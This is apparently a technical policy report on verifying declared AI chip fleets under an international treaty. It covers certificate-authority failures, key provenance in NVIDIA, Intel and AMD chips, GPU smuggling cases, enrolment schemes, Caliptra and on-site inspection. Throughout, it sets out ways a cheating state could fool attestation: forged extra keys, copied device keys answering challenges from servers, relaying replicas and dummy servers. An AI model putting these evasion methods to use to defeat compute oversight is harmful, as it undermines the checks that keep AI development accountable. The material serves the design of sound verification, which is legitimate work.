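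DigiNotar could not identify every certificate it had signed. Fox-IT found serial numbers on its systems that matched no known certificate. Until September 1, DigiNotar's revocation service returned "good" for any serial number it hadn't revoked, including unknown ones. DigiNotar then changed the service to return "revoked" for unknown numbers. The browser makers dropped its root certificates, and the company went bankrupt the same month. But the Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own online services, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. A verifier with 20,000 real chips under a compromised provisioner would face a similar problem, because rejecting the provisioner's certificates would also reject the real chips.

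In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in a public log that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec's employees, not an intruder, had made it during internal testing. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes. After searching again, Symantec counted another 164 for real domain names and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered. Its first count had been too low by a factor of more than 100, though there was no sign that it was trying to help an attacker.

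In both cases, Google could recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had requested. An extra H100 key carries the serial number of a GPU that doesn't exist, so there is no owner to complain. A chipmaker acting deliberately would also be more careful than DigiNotar's intruder or Symantec's testers, who didn't have to show an inspector consistent numbers.

### Chips nobody declared

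In the example, the prover needed extra keys only because the verifier knew the prover had bought 100,000 chips. If the verifier hadn't known, the prover could have declared 90,000 and hidden the other 10,000 without forging anything. All 90,000 checks would pass, and an inspector counting chips in the declared data centre would find exactly 90,000.

A certificate is evidence that a chip with a certain key exists. The verifier also wants to know that no other chips exist, which no number of certificates can show. For this reason, Baker and colleagues separate the goal of checking that declared computing follows the rules from the goal of checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. To find hidden chips, they look to sources such as intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

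The chipmaker may have done nothing wrong. It can guard its signing keys perfectly and still lose track of chips after it sells them, as the smuggling of NVIDIA's GPUs into China shows.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted GPUs to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. On December 8, 2026, the department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* added a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and named Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, as one of the parties behind the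 purchases. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and used other companies as a front. No court has yet tested these allegations. One defendant is awaiting trial, and Shao and another are fugitives.

How the smugglers allegedly passed inspections matters for attestation. Prosecutors say they set up thousands of non-working replica servers in a rented warehouse and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers. They allegedly staged the replicas for an audit by the server manufacturer and later reused some for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. By then the real servers were already in China.

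Challenging each GPU would have caught this, since a replica that doesn't work can't sign anything, so local checking would be an improvement on reading stickers. But a better-equipped smuggler could put a cheap computer in each replica to relay the challenges to the real chips over the internet. If the chipmaker supplied extra keys, the replicas could sign without the connection. Inspectors who only counted boxes would then find 100,000, and the verification software would report the same number.

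When NVIDIA tried to count Megaspeed's chips, it catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs, although Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that customers often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed seemed not to want NVIDIA to look in all the boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that NVIDIA then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but that Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

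Attestation couldn't have settled the matter. A chip in a box has no power and can't answer a challenge, so a missing response looks the same whether the chip is in a warehouse in Malaysia or is being deliberately hidden. Even if all 86,000 catalogued GPUs had passed, the other 50,000 would have remained unexplained.

Huang did acknowledge at the hearing that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even the low estimate of 290,000 is nearly three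 times the entire declared fleet in the example.

These chips and their certificates are genuine, so the chips would normally pass a local check if anyone ran one. If NVIDIA learned their serial numbers, it could revoke the certificates, and the chips would then fail the check. But they would still go on training models, since an H100 doesn't need a valid certificate to compute.

The evidence that undeclared chips exist has come from prosecutors, journalists and customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. To find undeclared chips, a verifier would have to compare the prover's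 declaration with records like these or with a count of the chips that left production.

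## Can the chipmaker keep copies of device keys?

The chipmaker can keep copies if it ever possesses the keys. At 48 bytes each, a common size, the keys for all 100,000 declared chips would take up less than 5 MB, about as much as one photograph. Whether anyone could have saved copies depends on how the keys were created.

### Three ways to make a device key

The simplest way for a chipmaker to keep copies is through key injection. A machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it into the chip, typically by burning fuses, tiny links that each store one bit permanently. Flashbots calls this common practice and gives a secret in Intel's SGX processors as an example. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy, and so can anyone who handles the key on its way to the chip. For example, if a computer at headquarters generates the key and a factory burns it in, the factory's computers also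 hold it for a while. An honest chipmaker will delete the key afterwards, but the verifier can't check this from outside. Flashbots therefore rules out injection for its own designs.

The chip can also generate the key itself. A circuit called a true random-number generator turns electrical noise into random bits, and the chip burns these into its own fuses. It then outputs only the public key, which the chipmaker certifies. By design this leaves no copy, because the secret never leaves the chip. For that to hold, several things must be true of the circuit:

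- Only the generator can write to the key store. Flashbots suggests leaving out the ordinary write connection, so that the only wires into the store come from the generator.
- Nothing outside can read the bits. Chipmakers need a way to test the generator, and they have to disable it before the chip makes its real key.
- The part of the chip that signs with the key doesn't leak it.
- Nobody can predict the bits, including the people who designed the generator.

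The last condition is the hardest to check. The designer could quietly replace the noise circuit with one that encrypts the chip's serial number under a master key. The results would look random, and all 100,000 device keys would be different, but the designer could recompute any of them from the serial number and a 32-byte master key, without storing any device keys. A tester who sampled the output and checked its distribution would catch a badly built generator but would miss this substitution. Flashbots cites that test as the reason random-number generators are easier to verify.

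Key generators also fail by accident. In 2017, researchers found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon produced keys with a hidden pattern, which let an attacker work out the secret key from the public one without extracting it from the device. ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017) reports that Estonia had to block the certificates of 760,000 identity cards that November.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from the chip's silicon. Two transistors with the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage because no factory can make them identical. A PUF measures many of these differences and turns them into a number. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, explains that engineers call these circuits "manufacturer resistant" because the manufacturer can neither predict nor control the variations.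 The chip can derive the key again each time it powers on, so it doesn't have to store the key.

Heat, voltage and ageing change the measurements slightly, and a key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors, often with the help of stored data. PUFs that generate keys are already in wide commercial use, especially in small internet-connected devices. But Bellemare cautions that their security limits need more study, and it is very difficult to prove in theory that nobody can clone one.

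Whether a PUF is enough for a verifier who distrusts the chipmaker depends on what the verifier thinks the chipmaker might do. Bellemare describes Sanctum, a research processor whose threat model assumes an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, which may try to read the key but builds the chip as designed. A PUF works well against that manufacturer. A dishonest one could add a connection that outputs the PUF's number during testing, or a circuit that ignores the PUF and uses a key from elsewhere. Bellemare points out that a PUF helps to secure the key but doesn't show that the rest of the chip matches its design, unless the key depends on the entire circuit.

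So both kinds of internal generation rule out copies only if the circuit is what the chipmaker says it is, which has to be checked by physical inspection. They are still much better than injection, where one dishonest employee can keep a copy in a few bytes of storage. To get copies from a PUF or an internal generator, somebody has to alter the design of the chip, and the alteration stays in the silicon, where an inspector might find it.

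Flashbots would combine the two, so that an attacker needs two secrets. It would also have the chip wait to generate its random key until it reaches its operator or a verifier examines it, which gives the people who handled it earlier less opportunity. (The owner could add its own randomness at that point.)

None of these methods makes a key permanently safe, because someone with enough skill and physical access may be able to extract it from a chip in use.

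### What is known about real chips

Real chips are often described as having a key burned into fuses during manufacture. This description covers where the key is stored but not where it came from, because fuses can hold either an injected key or one that the chip generated.

An Intel SGX processor has two root secrets, the Root Provisioning Key and the Root Seal Key. On a support page last reviewed in July 2024, Intel answers a customer who couldn't confirm that the Root Seal Key is kept private from Intel. Intel says it randomly generates the key, burns it into the fuses and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". If there were traces to remove, Intel's systems must have held the key, or something that reveals it, at least briefly.

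By contrast, Intel generates the Root Provisioning Key for each processor and stores a copy in a protected data centre, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, which cites older SGX documentation. Safeheron, a vendor of security products for digital assets, similarly says that Intel generates the keys in a dedicated facility, keeps a database of them and sends them to several production sites. According to heise online, Intel no longer publishes documentation on the key.

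The key that matters most for attestation, which Intel certifies, is derived from both secrets. On this account, Intel keeps one secret and says it has deleted the other. If it had kept both, it could impersonate a processor, and customers can't check that the deletion happened.

The reconstruction by Gu and colleagues shows that the device key is written into the fuses of NVIDIA's H100 during manufacture, but doesn't establish where the key comes from. NVIDIA states that the key in each switch tray's security chip, the TPM, derives from an "Endorsement Hierarchy". Keys in this hierarchy are derived from a seed inside the TPM, so a verifier would want to know who created the seed. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have publicly answered the equivalent question for its GPUs.

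According to Bellemare, the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's devices, creates its root secret with a random-number generator. Flashbots says Apple stores the key in fuses. If these accounts are correct, generating keys inside the chip is practical for mass-market products, and a chipmaker that injects keys instead can't easily claim it has no alternative.

An AMD processor's key changes with its firmware, yet customers can fetch the certificate for a new firmware version in advance. To sign that certificate, AMD needs a public key that the processor may not have used yet. AMD might have recorded a great many public keys when it made the processor, or it might be able to compute the keys itself, which would mean it holds the processor's secret or something derived from it. This is an inference from the certificates, not a statement by AMD, so a verifier should ask AMD which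 method it uses.

### Why a copy is harder to find than an extra key

Extra keys can answer for 10,000 chips that the prover has moved to a secret site, but a headcount in the halls exposes them.

If the prover has copies of the device keys, it can leave all 100,000 H100s where they are. It loads unapproved firmware onto 10,000 of them and trains the forbidden model in the declared data centre. When a challenge arrives for one of these chips, the prover's network diverts it to a server that holds a copy of the chip's key. The server fills in the approved measurements and signs them. The verifier's list of 100,000 keys is correct, as are the sales records and the inspector's count, which both show 100,000 chips.

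The table compares this with the two methods from the previous section, assuming that the sales records are complete and that the verifier has a full list of genuine keys from before the agreement.

| What the verifier compares | Extra key | Undeclared chip | Key copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | Valid | Nobody sends the chip a challenge | Valid |
| Declared keys and chips in the halls | More keys than chips | Agree | Agree |
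| Declared keys and sales records | Can agree | More chips sold than declared | Agree |
| Declared keys and the earlier list | Extra key isn't on the list | Chip is on the list but not declared | Agree |

The last row matters most, because a copied key is already on the earlier list and belongs there.

A copy of a device key also remains usable after a firmware update. A server with an H100's device key can generate and certify the new attestation key without contacting NVIDIA.

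Copies are less dangerous than extra keys in one respect. A chipmaker that controls a signing key can certify an extra key whenever its government asks, but it can supply a copy of a device key only if it saved the key when the chip was made or can recompute it. If the H100s in the data centre generated their own keys properly in 2023, the chipmaker couldn't comply with a 2027 order to hand them over. But if somebody saved the keys in 2023, watching the production line in 2027 won't make those chips' keys secret again.

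### When double use shows

A copy gives itself away only if the chip and the copy both leave traces, and the traces don't fit together.

One way to do this is with a counter. Suppose each chip numbers its reports, and one chip has reached 500. A server with a copy of its key then signs reports 501 to 520 for the verifier. Later an inspector connects a laptop directly to the chip, and the chip signs its own report 501. The verifier now has two different reports with the same number from the same key, which a properly working chip can't produce.

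The H100's report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, has no such counter, so adding one would require a design change. The prover could also get around a counter, because it has the chip as well as the copied key and can make the chip sign 20 throwaway reports until the counts match. A thief who has copied a stranger's key can't do that, because the stranger still has the device. Counters are therefore a better defence against thieves than against a treaty party that cheats with its own chips.

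Simultaneous sessions are more promising. The inspector's laptop sends a challenge directly to the chip while a colleague at home challenges the same key over the network. If the chip reports unapproved firmware and the colleague receives a report of approved firmware in the same second, somebody else has the key. The prover can best evade this test by restoring the approved firmware before the inspector reaches the chip, so the inspector must arrive with little warning. The test also assumes that the chip measures its own firmware accurately.

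Distance can also expose a copy. Suppose the same key answers a user in Frankfurt and a user in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of each other, and each answer arrives fast enough to show that the responding machine is nearby. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, which takes a signal about 50 milliseconds in optical fibre, so a single chip can't have given both answers. But the users would notice only if they compared records, and only if the prover carelessly used the chip and the copy in public at the same time.

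A careful prover would use the copied key, never the chip itself, to answer every remote challenge for a given chip. The verifier would then see one key with one consistent history, so analyzing the logs would not reveal the copy. An unused copy is even harder to detect because it exists only where someone stored it.

### Estonia's identity cards

The best-documented case of a manufacturer making keys outside the chip involves Estonia's identity cards. A card's secret keys let its holder use government services, sign legally binding documents and vote online. The state's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required each card's chip to generate these keys and never release them.

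In 2013, soon after press reports about American efforts to weaken encryption, the digital-rights campaigner Otto de Voogd asked in ERR News' *The Flaw in the Estonian ID Card* how cardholders could know that they had the only copies of their keys. The article adds that even if a key never left the card, anyone who controlled or logged the card's random data might be able to work it out. Kivimägi, head of cyber security at the Interior Ministry's IT centre, replied in *Rebuttal* that the cards generated their own keys from electrical noise, and that this ruled out the state having copies.

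The official account, ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, states that Gemalto generated the keys of some Estonian ID cards outside the chip. These were older cards renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Whoever generated such a key could have used the card's electronic functions without the card or its PIN.

Parsovs (2020), a researcher at the University of Tartu, discovered the problem by analysing certificates from the state's public repository. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* reports that several cards belonging to different people contained the same secret key, so the holders could have impersonated each other. Two chips that generate their own keys properly will practically never produce the same one.

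The keys also showed statistical signs of their origin. They were RSA keys, and the public half of an RSA key contains the product of two primes. The way a device chooses the primes affects the first digits of the product. CRoCS's *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020), a presentation from a research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, shows that the product's leading byte should have been between 144 and 167 if the card's chip had made the key. Some of the Estonian keys had a leading byte outside this range.

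Parsovs told the authorities in February 2017. They asked the security company Cybernetica to check, and it concluded that 74,581 cards had keys generated outside the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 of these cards were still valid when the state announced the finding in May 2018, and it cancelled their certificates from June 1.

Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told Postimees that Gemalto's motive was probably to save time, because a card can take minutes to generate its keys and people were waiting at the counter. The police sued Gemalto for €152 million that September. According to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*, the police argued that the breach could only have happened with the company's knowledge and deliberate action. Gemalto said it hadn't breached its contract.

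Even with a contract, an audit and its own experts, the government could establish only that the keys had existed outside the cards, not what had happened to them there or whether anyone had kept copies. The authorities knew of no misuse. Ansper said it would take a very thorough investigation to find out whether anyone had stolen keys, and wasn't sure that even this would succeed.

A verifier of AI chips would have less evidence to work with. Checking all 100,000 public keys for duplicates is easy and worth doing, but Gemalto's duplicates were a mistake, and a chipmaker that wanted to keep copies would have no reason to put the same key into two chips. The statistical test is unlikely to help either. Attestation on current chips generally relies on elliptic-curve keys, where the secret is a random number in a certain range and a fixed formula gives the public key. If the random numbers are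 good, a key generated on a factory computer looks the same as one generated on the chip.

### The SecurID theft

A chipmaker that keeps copies for honest reasons can still have them stolen. The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. A token calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed, which the factory stores in it. The customer's server needs the same seed to check the code, so the design requires at least one copy. RSA had shipped about 25 million authentication devices by March 2011, according to Dark Reading's *RSA breach leaves customers bracing for worst*.

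On March 17, 2011, RSA told its customers that attackers had broken into its systems and taken "certain information", some of it about SecurID. RSA said it was confident that the stolen information didn't allow a direct attack on any SecurID customer, but conceded that it could help weaken SecurID's protection as part of a broader attack. RSA repeated the vague phrase "certain information" when it testified to Congress that October.

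People usually describe this as a theft of seeds, though neither statement mentions them. RSA's response supports that reading. In June, after an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, the company offered to replace the tokens of high-risk customers. Its chairman confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information. A new token has a new seed, so replacing tokens makes sense if the attackers had the old seeds or could work them out. Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends 66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* reports that RSA's parent company spent $66 million on replacements and on monitoring customers' transactions.

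RSA noticed the intrusion because it was monitoring its own network. The tokens couldn't have revealed it, since a copied seed produces the same codes as the original. A chipmaker's database of device keys would be an equally attractive target, including for the prover's intelligence service, which might then copy the keys without the chipmaker's knowledge.

A leak of device keys would also cost far more to fix. RSA could mail its customers new tokens, but the H100's device key is permanent, so a verifier that learned of a leak would have to reject the chip or find another way to identify it. At $25,000 per chip, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion.

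## Can the verifier replace the chipmaker's certificates with its own?

The verifier can replace the chipmaker's certificates with its own, but it has to rely on the chipmaker's certificates once for each chip. It checks the chip's certificate chain, issues its own certificate for the chip's key, and from then on accepts only certificates that chain to its own root. Recording or certifying a chip's key in this way is called enrolment.

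Data-centre companies want to replace chipmakers' certificates with their own for commercial reasons. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a specification for this, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. An operator with devices from a dozen suppliers could check them all against one root certificate, and would be less exposed if someone stole a supplier's signing key. The draft is unfinished, and its section on confidential computing, the protected mode that GPU attestation was designed for, is still only a placeholder.

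### Enrolling one chip

Under the draft, enrolment goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier chooses which of the chip's keys to certify. A chip can have several identity keys, and it calculates each from different inputs, such as the factory secret alone or the factory secret plus a hash of the firmware.
2. The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce and asks for a certificate request, a small file containing the public key. The chip puts the request, the nonce and a list of the key's inputs into an envelope, and signs the envelope with an attestation key that chains to the chipmaker's root.
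3. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and the chain. If they are correct, it signs a certificate for the public key, and the chip stores this in a numbered slot. The chipmaker's certificate stays in slot 0.
4. At later checks, the verifier asks the chip to answer from the new slot, and follows the chain up to its own root.

Under the existing standard, only the key in question signs the request, so a laptop with a new key pair could produce a valid request. The signed envelope addresses this gap by tying the key to an identity the chipmaker has already certified.

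A chip can hold certificates from several certifiers at once, so both states could enrol the same 100,000 chips and each use its own root.

If the verifier certifies a key that depends on the firmware, the certificate stops working when the firmware changes and works again when the old firmware returns. A chip that ran forbidden firmware on Tuesday and Wednesday would pass on Thursday if the old firmware were back. To exclude a chip permanently, the verifier needs a revocation list, which the draft leaves out of scope.

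### Before and after enrolment

The Open Compute Project acknowledges that issuing the new certificate depends on trust in the chipmaker's certificates. It calls this trust "point-in-time" because it doesn't extend past the moment of issue.

Suppose the verifier enrols the prover's 100,000 chips on March 1. In June, the prover's government orders the chipmaker to certify 10,000 extra keys. The new certificates chain correctly to the chipmaker's root, but the verifier's software no longer accepts that root, so it rejects them.

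If the government gives the same order in February, the prover can present 90,000 chips and 10,000 extra keys on March 1, with a server signing the envelopes for the missing chips. Every signature is valid, so the verifier certifies 10,000 chips that don't exist. If having its own certificates made the verifier less suspicious, it would have been better off without them. The Open Compute Project notes that an operator may be able to use other evidence besides the chipmaker's certificates at enrolment. A treaty verifier would need physical inspection to confirm that a real chip is present.

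The new certificate also doesn't protect against copied keys. It certifies a public key, so a server with a copy of the matching private key can use the certificate as well as the chip can.

Enrolment continues after March 1 because chips fail. If 5% fail each year, the prover will need 5,000 replacements a year, or about 100 a week, and the verifier relies on the chipmaker again for each one. The prover could report a working chip as broken, move it to a secret site and offer an extra key as the replacement. The verifier should ask for the broken chip before it enrols a new one.

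The verifier can now issue certificates itself, which may worry the prover. A dishonest verifier could certify a key on a laptop, use it to sign a fake report showing forbidden firmware, and accuse the prover of cheating. The two states can prevent this by both signing the list of enrolled keys, so that neither can add a key alone.

### Lists, first contact and logs

Once there is a signed list, the certificates are almost unnecessary. A file with a 32-byte hash of each of the 100,000 public keys is 3.2 MB. If both states freeze the file on March 1, the verification software can look up each key in it, and an extra key made in June will fail the check. The chips don't have to store anything new or support new commands.

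The chipmaker could provide a longer list, with the public key of every chip of that model it has certified worldwide. If the list had 4 million keys and owners could account for only 3.7 million of them, the verifier would have 300,000 possible undeclared chips to look for. However, the chipmaker writes this list, so it could leave off chips it wanted to hide or add spare keys for later use. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare the list with production records.

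If the chipmaker won't supply a list, the verifier can record each key at first contact, a method called pinning. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, uses pinning in Auditor, an app that checks whether a phone is genuine and unmodified. When a user first pairs two devices, the app generates a key in the phone's security hardware, and every later check requires the same key. GrapheneOS says the manufacturer's root provides only "weak verification" for the initial pairing.

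Pinning would let a treaty verifier check whether it was dealing with the same key as last time, but not whether that key was in a chip the first time. Auditor pins a key that the phone generated after leaving the factory, so someone who copied the phone's factory keys wouldn't automatically have it. The H100's device key, by contrast, dates from manufacture, so somebody may already have copied it before a verifier pins it.

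The chipmaker could also record every certificate it issues in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The verifier would refuse any key that wasn't in the log, so the chipmaker couldn't certify extra keys in secret, and outsiders could compare the number of entries with sales. The log can't show whether a logged key is in a chip, though. Google spotted Symantec's false certificates in a log like this, but an entry for an H100 that was never made has no owner to dispute it.

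### A secret added after delivery

To defeat a copy made in the factory, the chip needs a new key that depends on something the chipmaker never had. Caliptra, an open-source design for a small security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips, provides such a key. The block holds the chip's identity and measures its firmware.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the design's specification, the chip calculates its device key from a secret S that it receives in the factory. It also calculates a local key, which depends on S and on up to 32 bytes of further values, V, that its owner has it write into its fuses after delivery. In simplified form:

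device key = f(S)

local key = g(S, V)

Nobody can practically invert f or g. Someone who copied S in the factory can calculate the device key, but has to guess V to get the local key. If V is 32 random bytes, there are 2^256 possibilities. Writing V is optional, and if the owner leaves the fuses blank, the local key is no safer than the device key.

During enrolment, the owner receives a local key signed with the chip's device key. The owner registers that local key and checks the chip against it from then on. But the design is meant for the case where an attacker already has S and can therefore sign with the device key. A server with a copy of S could invent its own V and offer a forged local key. CHIPS Alliance therefore says that the device key's signature can't be the only evidence, and that enrolment has to withstand an attacker who intercepts the connection. Once the owner has registered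 a local key, it shouldn't accept a different one for that chip without enrolling the chip again.

Caliptra is designed to protect the chips' owner. Under a treaty, the owner is the prover, which is also the party under suspicion. If the prover chooses V and gets S from the chipmaker, it can calculate the local key and put that key on a server. So the verifier has to supply at least part of V and keep that part secret.

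The prover may object to the verifier supplying all of V, because a verifier that obtained S could then forge reports from the prover's chips. Caliptra stores V in two 16-byte slots, so each state could fill one as a compromise. CHIPS Alliance doesn't discuss this option. Even if one state knew everything else, it would still have to guess the other's 16 bytes. Trying every possible value would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second.

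All this works only if several things are true of the hardware:

- The chip uses the whole of V. A dishonest design could use only two bytes of it. The local key would still change when somebody wrote V, so the chip would appear to work, but anyone with S could find the key in at most 65,536 tries.
- Nobody sees the verifier's values on their way into the chip. The verifier can't send them through the prover's own server, for example.
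- The fuses are blank at enrolment, and nobody can rewrite them afterwards. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* puts V in separate areas of the fuse memory from S, for writing after the chip leaves the factory. But each fuse works only once, so a prover that had already filled both slots would leave the verifier no room.
- Nobody can read the fuses later. CHIPS Alliance recommends shielding them, but its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and the prover would have years alone with the chips.

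Because the design is open, the verifier can read it and check that V goes where it should. Reading the design doesn't show whether the chip in the data centre matches it.

Sending a chip back to the chipmaker for repair after enrolment could also expose S and V, since both are in its fuses by then. CHIPS Alliance says the design doesn't protect against somebody who obtains the fuse data at that stage. The verifier couldn't fix this by writing new values, because both slots would be full. It would be simpler for a treaty to require the prover to scrap failed chips under supervision.

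Caliptra also gives a chip's owner some control over firmware, which new certificates can't do. Both the chipmaker and the owner have to sign Caliptra's own firmware. A chip can store a hash of the owner's public key in its fuses and refuse to start this firmware without both signatures. If the two states stored the hash of a joint key there, the chipmaker could no longer change the firmware alone. In the reference design, however, the hash is stored during manufacture, so the states would have to arrange this before the chips were made.

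### Testing the measures

The table shows which measures would stop each kind of cheating if nobody physically inspected the chips at enrolment.

| Measure | Extra key made before enrolment | Extra key made after enrolment | Undeclared chip | Key copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own certificates | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen list of the declared keys | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chipmaker's frozen list of all keys | Only if the key isn't on the list | Yes | Partly: an honest list shows which chips are unaccounted for | No |
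| First-contact pinning | No | Yes, for chips the verifier has already met | No | No |
| Public log of issued keys | Only if the key isn't in the log | Only if the key isn't in the log | Partly, like the full list | No |
| Owner-added randomness, with the local keys on a frozen list | No | Yes | No | No, because a server with the factory secret can enrol a forged local key |

If inspectors confirm that each key they enrol comes from a real chip, every "No" in the column for earlier extra keys becomes a "Yes". Owner-added randomness then also stops copies of the factory secret, provided the hardware meets the conditions above. Inspection at enrolment doesn't help the other measures stop key copies, since the real chip and the copy have the same key. Undeclared chips remain a problem under every measure, because a chip that nobody presents for enrolment never has to pass a check.

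### What current products allow

Some NVIDIA products already accept customers' certificates. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network card that keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 and lets customers install their own chains in other slots. *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *BlueField-3 Certificates*, also from NVIDIA, describe the same option for two older cards. But NVIDIA supports only slot 0 when a customer requests signed measurements through the BlueField line's management controller, so the customer would need another way to use its own chain.

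NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips are stricter. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that they support only NVIDIA's attestation certificates. These separate security chips check a larger processor's firmware as it starts, and Gu and colleagues report that some H100 systems have one.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said publicly whether customers can install certificates on its AI GPUs, but indirect evidence suggests that they can't. The H100 certificate chain that Gu and colleagues reconstructed leads only to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a 2024 component of its open-source GPU driver, hard-codes settings described in a code comment as "the only supported configuration" and opens its secure session using the default certificate slot. The chip may support more than the driver does.

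A customer couldn't add support for its own certificates without NVIDIA. On NVIDIA's developer forum, mark-cooper asked whether an H100-style attestation key could sign other messages during normal work (*Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*). Someone who is apparently an NVIDIA employee replied that the hardware could do this in principle, but that NVIDIA has to write all firmware that runs on the GPU. NVIDIA might therefore be able to support customer certificates through a firmware update, though the reply wasn't about certificates.

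Owner-added randomness needs suitable fuses and circuits, so it would probably have to wait for new chips. The Open Compute Project (2025) lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but none of its products is on that list. Chip space is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and an H100 has more than 800.

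A verifier can still enrol today's H100s by keeping its own frozen list of their public keys. Each chip's device identity certificate contains its permanent public key, so the verification software can look that key up in the list instead of following the certificate chain to NVIDIA's root. The software then rejects any extra key that NVIDIA certifies after the list's date. But if somebody already has a copy of an H100's private device key, the verifier has no documented way to give that chip a new one.

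## What can physical inspection of chips settle?

A frozen list of keys helps the verifier only if each key belonged to a real chip on the day of enrolment, and no signature can establish that. Inspectors can check it in the data centre by finding the chip that holds each key, sealing it in place and watching it afterwards. This exposes extra keys, but it doesn't show whether the chips' circuits match the chipmaker's description. To check the circuits, someone has to examine the silicon of some chips in a laboratory.

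### Counting and sealing on site

Suppose again that 10,000 of the prover's 100,000 keys are extra keys standing in for chips at a secret site. H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so the inspectors expect 12,500 servers. The prover has filled 1,250 server cases with cheap computers that hold the extra keys, so the inspectors count 12,500 servers, as expected.

Reading serial numbers wouldn't expose the dummies. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that basic serial numbers don't hold up against somebody who is trying to cheat. So the inspectors unplug each server from the network, connect their own laptop and challenge every chip. A dummy can sign the answer, because it has a key. The inspectors therefore add one of the computing tests described earlier, such as the timed memory digest. With the network unplugged,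 the dummy can't pass this work to an H100 somewhere else. (The inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links.)

At ten minutes per server, the job takes about 2,080 hours, or 26 working days for ten teams. Meanwhile, the prover could move servers that have already passed inspection to a hall the inspectors haven't reached. The GPUs would repeat the computing test there while a small computer hidden in the case signed with extra keys. To prevent this, the inspectors seal each server as soon as it passes, using a tag that nobody can remove without visible damage. They also point cameras at the halls.

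*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification with tamper-proof cameras. It cites an arms control precedent, the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Scher and Thiergart think seals and video surveillance for AI chips would take one to five years to design and introduce, though they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also point out that these measures reveal tampering but don't prevent it.

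*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards around the hardware for as long as the agreement lasts, with spot checks of the seals. Cankaya wouldn't rely on seals alone because a state can practise defeating them in secret, on copies of the equipment, until it has a method that works.

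Frequent remote challenges can support the seals. Flashbots suggests challenging each chip at random times, every few minutes or hours, because some methods of extracting a key take several hours and probably destroy the chip. A chip that had been taken to a laboratory would miss its challenges. A broken network cable would have the same effect, so a missed challenge is only a reason to send an inspector. The method also cannot detect that a key was extracted before the challenges began.

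### Chips in other buildings

On-site checks work against extra keys because the prover has to produce something for every key it declares, but they can miss undeclared chips, which the prover doesn't have to produce.

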